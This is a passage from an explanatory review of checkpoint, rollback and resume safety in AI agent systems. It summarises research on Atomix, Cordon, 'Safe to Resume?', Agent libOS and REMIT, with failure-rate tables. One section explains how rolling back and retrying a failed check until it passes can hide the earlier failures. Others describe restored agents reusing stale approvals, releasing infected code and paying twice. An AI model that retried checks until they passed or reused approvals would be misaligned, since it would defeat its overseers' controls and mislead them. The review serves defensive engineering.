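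These options work best together. Each of the debugging agent's forks could have a private copy of the staging service, while a proxy holds the emails they send. After the operator chooses a fix and stops the other forks, the proxy can release the chosen fork's email. Cutting off the network completely is simpler and suits a search that only edits code and runs tests.

### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back actions or undoes them, depending on their type. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter specifying what the tool changes and whether the change is reversible.

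| Type of action | When it runs | What happens if the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | At once | Atomix cancels it |
| Deferrable, such as writing a local file | After the attempt succeeds | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | After the attempt succeeds | Atomix never sends it |

When an agent books a trip through Atomix, it gets real confirmations for the flight and hotel immediately, but Atomix holds its email and tells the agent that the email is waiting. If the flight booking then fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email. When a search runs several branches, Atomix commits the chosen one and treats the others as failed. The hotel can still see the bookings of the losing branches until Atomix cancels them, and it may charge a fee.

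Atomix also has to prevent two agents from overwriting each other's changes. It gives each group of actions a position *e* in a sequence and keeps a counter for every resource, such as a customer's order. The group can take effect only when

counter(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or changed

The software that coordinates the agents may raise a counter to *e* only after all earlier work on that resource has finished. If another agent has meanwhile changed something the group read, Atomix cancels the group and retries it. In 100 runs with four agents changing the same orders, no conflicting changes got through, compared with about five per run without protection.

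Mohammadi and colleagues also made 500 attempts fail just before an email was due to go out, and counted how many emails went out anyway. Every method sent all of another 500 emails that should have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

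Whenever a tool broke or timed out, the retry after restoring a checkpoint sent the email again. Atomix and two older methods sent no duplicates, but the older methods needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix. In a separate test with up to 16 branches, Atomix left no emails from losing branches. Compensation, which tries to undo an action after it has run, left one email per losing branch, or 3,000 over 200 trials with 16 branches.

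Atomix's main advantage is that it prevents unwanted actions. It didn't clearly help agents finish more tasks than checkpoints did. When 30% of tool calls failed in a customer-service benchmark, agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and agents that restored a checkpoint completed 16.

The Atomix prototype runs in a single process and controls only calls that go through its adapters. If an attempt ends by sending two emails and the second fails permanently, Atomix can't recall the first. It also doesn't assess whether an action is sensible. In one test without an added check, it let through all 22 invalid changes.

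### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines the whole task before anything leaves the sandbox. The system applies file changes to a private copy and puts messages and other outside requests in an outbox. It also records which results each action is based on. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step looks normal, but the record shows that the message is based on text containing the key. Cordon can then discard both the message and the file changes.

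Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks with such risks. Existing defences stopped the risk in time in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. Cordon's developers wrote the tasks around the kinds of risk it is designed to detect, so its success rate would probably be lower against unfamiliar ones. On two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Tasks took 23% longer on average when someone had to approve the risky actions and approved them all.

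Undoing a task's file changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review. This avoids duplicates, but an urgent message may not go out until someone reviews it. Like Atomix, Cordon can't hold actions by tools that bypass it.

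Both systems protect an action only until they release it. If the operator later restores a snapshot from before the release, the agent may write the same email again. Atomix's duplicate check would probably miss the second email, because the identifiers in its published examples include the action's position in the sequence, which changes on a new attempt. The harness therefore still has to keep a list of outside effects that survives the rollback and check each new request against it.

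## Can a restored agent act on approvals and checks that no longer hold?

Suppose the debugging agent finds malicious code in the web application's repository. It removes the code, scans the repository and records that the scan was clean. A later step fails for an unrelated reason, and the operator restores the files to their state before the clean-up. This brings back the malicious code, but the agent still has its record of the clean scan. If it has been told to release the application after a clean scan, it may now release the malicious version.

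*Safe to Resume?* starts from a case in which a scan result is genuine and the restore has brought back every file exactly as it was, but the scan never covered these files. The same can happen with an approval or a test result, because each is a judgment about something that a restore can change.

### What a restore has to keep together

The paper calls the missing requirement execution continuity. The states, decisions, assumptions and outside effects that an agent carries through a restore must all fit one run that could have happened without a restore, under the same rules. Restoring each part correctly doesn't ensure this, because the parts can come from different times. After a restore at time *r* from a checkpoint made at time *c*, the agent continues from

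situation = [*S*(*c*), *U*, *W*(*r*)]

where *S*(*c*) is the saved state, *U* is any part of the agent that the checkpoint doesn't cover, and *W*(*r*) is the outside world as it is now. *U* may be newer than the checkpoint if that part kept running, or older if it started again from scratch.

Sometimes the combination could never occur in an uninterrupted run, such as a clean scan result alongside infected code. In other cases it could occur, but it allows a step that no uninterrupted run would permit, such as a second payment under an approval for only one. The paper identifies five types of failure.

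| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's own state | The agent's records show that it validated a configuration file, but a crash has replaced the file with the original template |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation is from after the tests passed, and the code is from before the fix |
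| External mismatch | Something outside has changed since the checkpoint | A saved list of recipients still includes an employee who has left |
| Unbound replay | A repeated step turns out differently, and nothing ties it to the earlier result | A random selection of tests finds a bug the first time and misses it the second time |
| Unrecorded external effect | An action outside the sandbox remains, but the agent's record of it is gone | The agent creates a cloud key, loses the record and creates another, so nobody tracks the first key |

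### Mismatches in three frameworks

Three existing frameworks produced harmful results in tests that didn't change any checkpoint. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, had files from before a malware clean-up and a scan result from after it, so it released the infected repository as verified.

In Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, the restored task history showed a mail-forwarding rule still to be created for a disposable test mailbox. The mail service had since switched to the user's real mailbox, so the agent created the rule there. In LangGraph, which saves a workflow's state after each step, the saved state showed a payment as approved but not yet made. The payment service had already made it, and the agent paid again under the same approval.

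The mailbox error was possible because the request applied to whichever mailbox was active instead of naming the test mailbox. Agents often save references like this, whose meaning can change later. The researchers found 1,357 of them in their test runs, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend saving exact values instead, such as a date, a version number or a mailbox ID.

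### How often restores fail in tests

The researchers also ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks (1,735 runs). About 70% of the tasks came from Terminal-Bench, and the others involved a shell, a database or a simulated household. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for each type of failure. The table gives the share of runs in which they found each one.

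| Framework | What it restores | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Workflow records | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Workflow records | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Files and the latest conversation turn | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Files, task history or both | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
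| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B had neither of the internal failures because its snapshots capture files and memory at the same moment. The other three types remained because a machine snapshot can't stop external systems from changing or ensure that the model produces the same action again. The internal failures can also return if the harness runs outside the machine, because the snapshot then leaves out its approvals and conversation.

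Hermes and Cline save more than LangGraph and CrewAI do, but a restore in either can leave the files and the conversation at different points in the task, a problem LangGraph and CrewAI avoided. Cline lets the user restore files and task history separately. Hermes can restore files from many turns ago but removes only the latest turn from the conversation.

In the study, state counted as "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Losing an ordinary file that the task needs would therefore count as a security failure, so the percentages don't measure how often a restore creates a real security hole. The high rate of unbound replay is unsurprising, because a language model often takes a different path when it repeats a step.

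A manual review confirmed 98.7% of the reported failures, but it used the same broad definition. The researchers then picked 30 failures and built a working attack for each. Every attack assumed the agent had loaded instructions written by the attacker. So such failures can be exploited, but the study can't show how many would be exploitable in ordinary use.

One model, DeepSeek-V4, ran the agents and analysed their records. Another model might recheck its work more often after a restore. Few of the tasks made lasting changes to outside services, so an operator whose agent sends emails or makes payments should expect unrecorded effects in far more than 2% of restores.

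### Saving before or after an outside action

An agent can take an external action and then save a record of it, or save the record first. The researchers compared the two orders in 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed resources. In every run, they caused a failure between the action and the save, then restored the latest checkpoint.

When the agent acted before saving, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows because the restored agent had no record of the action and repeated it. Recovery went wrong in 93 when the agent saved before acting, because the restored agent skipped an action that was recorded but had never happened.

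The test triggered the failure at the worst possible point every time, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Shortening the gap between the action and its record makes them less likely, but a gap remains as long as the two are in separate systems, unless the outside service helps, for example by recognising repeated request identifiers.

Without such help, the operator can at least choose the less harmful mistake. Acting before saving is reasonable for a reminder email because a duplicate does little harm. Saving first is safer for a large bank transfer, provided that someone checks for payments that never went out.

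### Retrying until a check passes

A rollback can give an agent another try at a check that it has just failed. *Safe to Resume?* calls this retry amplification. If a check misses a fault with probability *p*, and the agent can repeat it *n* times independently, then

chance that the fault gets through = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A check that misses a fault 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of missing it at least once in ten independent tries.

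| Chance of a miss in one try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

This can happen without an attacker, for example when a harness rolls back after every failed check and runs the step again. If the rollback also removes the record of the failures, the final state shows only the pass.

The formula overstates the danger when the tries aren't independent. Suppose a scanner always misses the same 10% of faults and always detects the rest. Repeating the scan leaves the chance of a miss at 10%. Random tests come closer to the formula. A language model's review is probably somewhere in between, because its answers vary but it may overlook the same kind of fault each time.

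Retrying is legitimate if the agent has changed its code in response to the failure. To prevent retries of unchanged code, the harness can store every failed result and a hash of the code outside the recovery boundary, and refuse to check the same version again. Adding a blank line would produce a new hash, though, so the harness should also limit the total number of tries.

Another option is to require two independent passes. This reduces the chance of a miss from 10% to 1% per try, and from 65% to about 10% over ten tries. It also doubles the work of checking, and if the check sometimes raises false alarms, sound code will fail more often.

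### Tying a check to a fingerprint

A hash can also tie a passed check to what it covered. The harness stores the hash of the scanned files with the scan result and recomputes the hash before the release. In the opening example, the restored files would have a different hash, so the agent would have to scan them again.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that uses this method for human approvals. The system sits between an agent and its resources and decides which actions to carry out. When a person allows the agent to send sensitive data, the approval is valid for one agent, one recipient and one exact set of data. It also specifies a deadline and the versions of the sources behind the data. The system checks the request against all of these terms just before sending the data, and the approval works only once.

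Agent libOS protects code repositories in a similar way. Before the agent changes a repository, it has to supply a fingerprint of the repository's files, branches and configuration from an earlier read. The system refuses the change if the repository no longer matches.

Deciding what the fingerprint should include is hard. A test result depends on the installed packages and configuration as well as the code. If the fingerprint covers only the code, the operator could restore older packages and the agent would still rely on the result. If it covers the whole disk, even a new log entry invalidates the result.

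A fingerprint also can't detect changes outside the sandbox, such as an employee leaving. A scan result can go out of date even when the files haven't changed, because researchers have discovered new malware, so results also need an expiry date. The harness has to make the comparison itself, because a model that reads "scan passed" in its conversation may go ahead without it.

### Judgments that have spread

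By the time someone withdraws a scan result, the agent may have written "this package is safe" into its long-term memory, repeated the claim in a summary and installed the package in another project. Withdrawing the result doesn't correct the memory or the summary, or remove the package.

*Always-On Agents* suggests that little research deals with this problem. The survey found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Retrieval of stored information appears in 269 of them, writing in 200, and validation in only 87.

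The 27 works also address different problems. Some restore a stored fact, some reverse a half-finished workflow, and some undo an effect outside the agent, which is the rarest and most important kind according to the survey. The figure counts research works, so it doesn't show how many products offer a rollback, but it suggests that an operator will find few tested methods for tracing everything a bad judgment has influenced.

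Updates have a similar weakness because, according to the survey, a system that corrects a stored fact rarely re-examines the summaries and skills it derived from the old one. The record of sources that helps clean up a poisoned memory would help here too if it also listed the checks each entry relied on.

### Asking again for permission

Permissions can lapse between a checkpoint and a restore. Agent libOS deals with this when it forks an agent from a checkpoint. It compares the saved permissions with those in force now and keeps only what both allow:

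permissions of the fork ⊆ saved permissions ∩ current permissions

It then removes any permission that has a limited number of uses. Suppose that on Friday the debugging agent had permission to read the staging database, write to it, and delete one customer record. Over the weekend, an administrator withdraws the permission to write. A fork on Monday can read the database but can't write to it. It also has to ask again before deleting the record, even if nobody has used that approval. This would stop the reuse of single-use approvals that Zheng and colleagues demonstrated.

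Agent libOS also discards actions that the model had requested but the system hadn't carried out at the checkpoint, so the fork has to decide again what to do.

The evidence for the fork rule is thin. Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks without a language model. None of the 119 effects that took place under the full system was unauthorised, compared with one of 120 without the fork rule. The tasks don't show how often real forks would misuse old permissions.

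Agent libOS saves the agent's records, messages and tools rather than a whole virtual machine. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine would bring back a logged-in browser with all its old access, and nothing inside the machine would filter that access. Operators who use such snapshots have to check permissions outside the machine, for example in a proxy that holds the keys.

Asking for approval again doesn't establish whether an earlier judgment is still true. The agent may have permission to release software and still release the wrong version. A prompt injection can also lead it to misuse a permission it properly holds. Agent libOS can't check programs that bypass it, and it can't undo external effects. People who have to approve the same thing after every restore may also stop reading what they approve.

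### A contract for resuming

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, asks what a framework should guarantee when a paused or crashed workflow continues. The answer is a contract with six main requirements:

- The workflow continues from the last saved state.
- Each outside action happens at most once in each branch.
- If someone deliberately gives a new answer to an earlier question, the new branch follows the new answer.
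- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
- An approval takes effect only once.
- Identical saved records always lead to the same decision about which steps to rerun.

Khan wrote a reference design in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to check them. The largest check covered all 7.4 million states that the design could reach within set limits, and a separate machine-checked proof covered the design without those limits. These results show that a design can meet all the requirements at once, but not that any existing framework does. Khan therefore tested five frameworks, mostly with fixed programs in place of a language model, and found that no two behaved alike.

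LangGraph ignored changed answers in all 80 runs with live Claude models. Suppose a manager approves the debugging agent's upgrade, but refuses it when the operator returns to the same question. LangGraph stores the refusal but continues as if the manager had approved again.

This happens because LangGraph reuses the first recorded answer so that an accidental repeat of the same message does no harm. A second "yes" might be a duplicate that the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both cases correctly if the two messages are identical, because any fixed response is wrong for one of them. The sender therefore has to mark a new branch explicitly.

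An approval could also take effect more than once, for example if someone clicks "approve" twice and two servers handle the clicks. In Khan's tests, when 16 processes resumed the same paused LangGraph workflow at once, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions, with both databases tested. There were no duplicates when the processes resumed the workflow one after another.

An approval can be used more than once until the approved step ends, because LangGraph doesn't reliably record it as used before then. In one test with a two-second step, all four processes acted on the same approval even when their starts were spread over a second. LangGraph's saved state afterwards showed only one branch, so an investigator would need an outside record to find the duplicate actions.

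CrewAI's documentation says its checkpoint feature won't rerun completed work, but it did in Khan's test. The final saved state looked correct even though the action had happened twice. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeats some steps, but its documentation warns developers to make them safe to repeat.

### Repairing the framework and what remains

Khan's repair, REMIT, is an add-on between LangGraph and its database. It stops duplicate approvals by making each process claim the approval in the shared database when it loads the saved state. The database accepts only one claim, and the other processes stop before the step begins. With two competing processes, the action ran exactly once in each of ten repetitions, even when the processes were on different machines. An earlier version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, by which time the action could already have run.

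This protection is off by default. LangGraph uses the same call to load a workflow for running and for display, so just viewing a paused agent could use up its approval. Khan mechanically verified REMIT's core rules but not the whole program, and did not test what happens when the network between the machines fails.

REMIT works inside the framework, while ACRFence would check outgoing requests. Neither removes the need for request identifiers. Khan's contract governs how often an approval takes effect but doesn't govern what the approval covers. A framework could meet all six of its requirements and still release the malicious code in the opening example, because the contract doesn't connect a scan result to the files the agent scanned.
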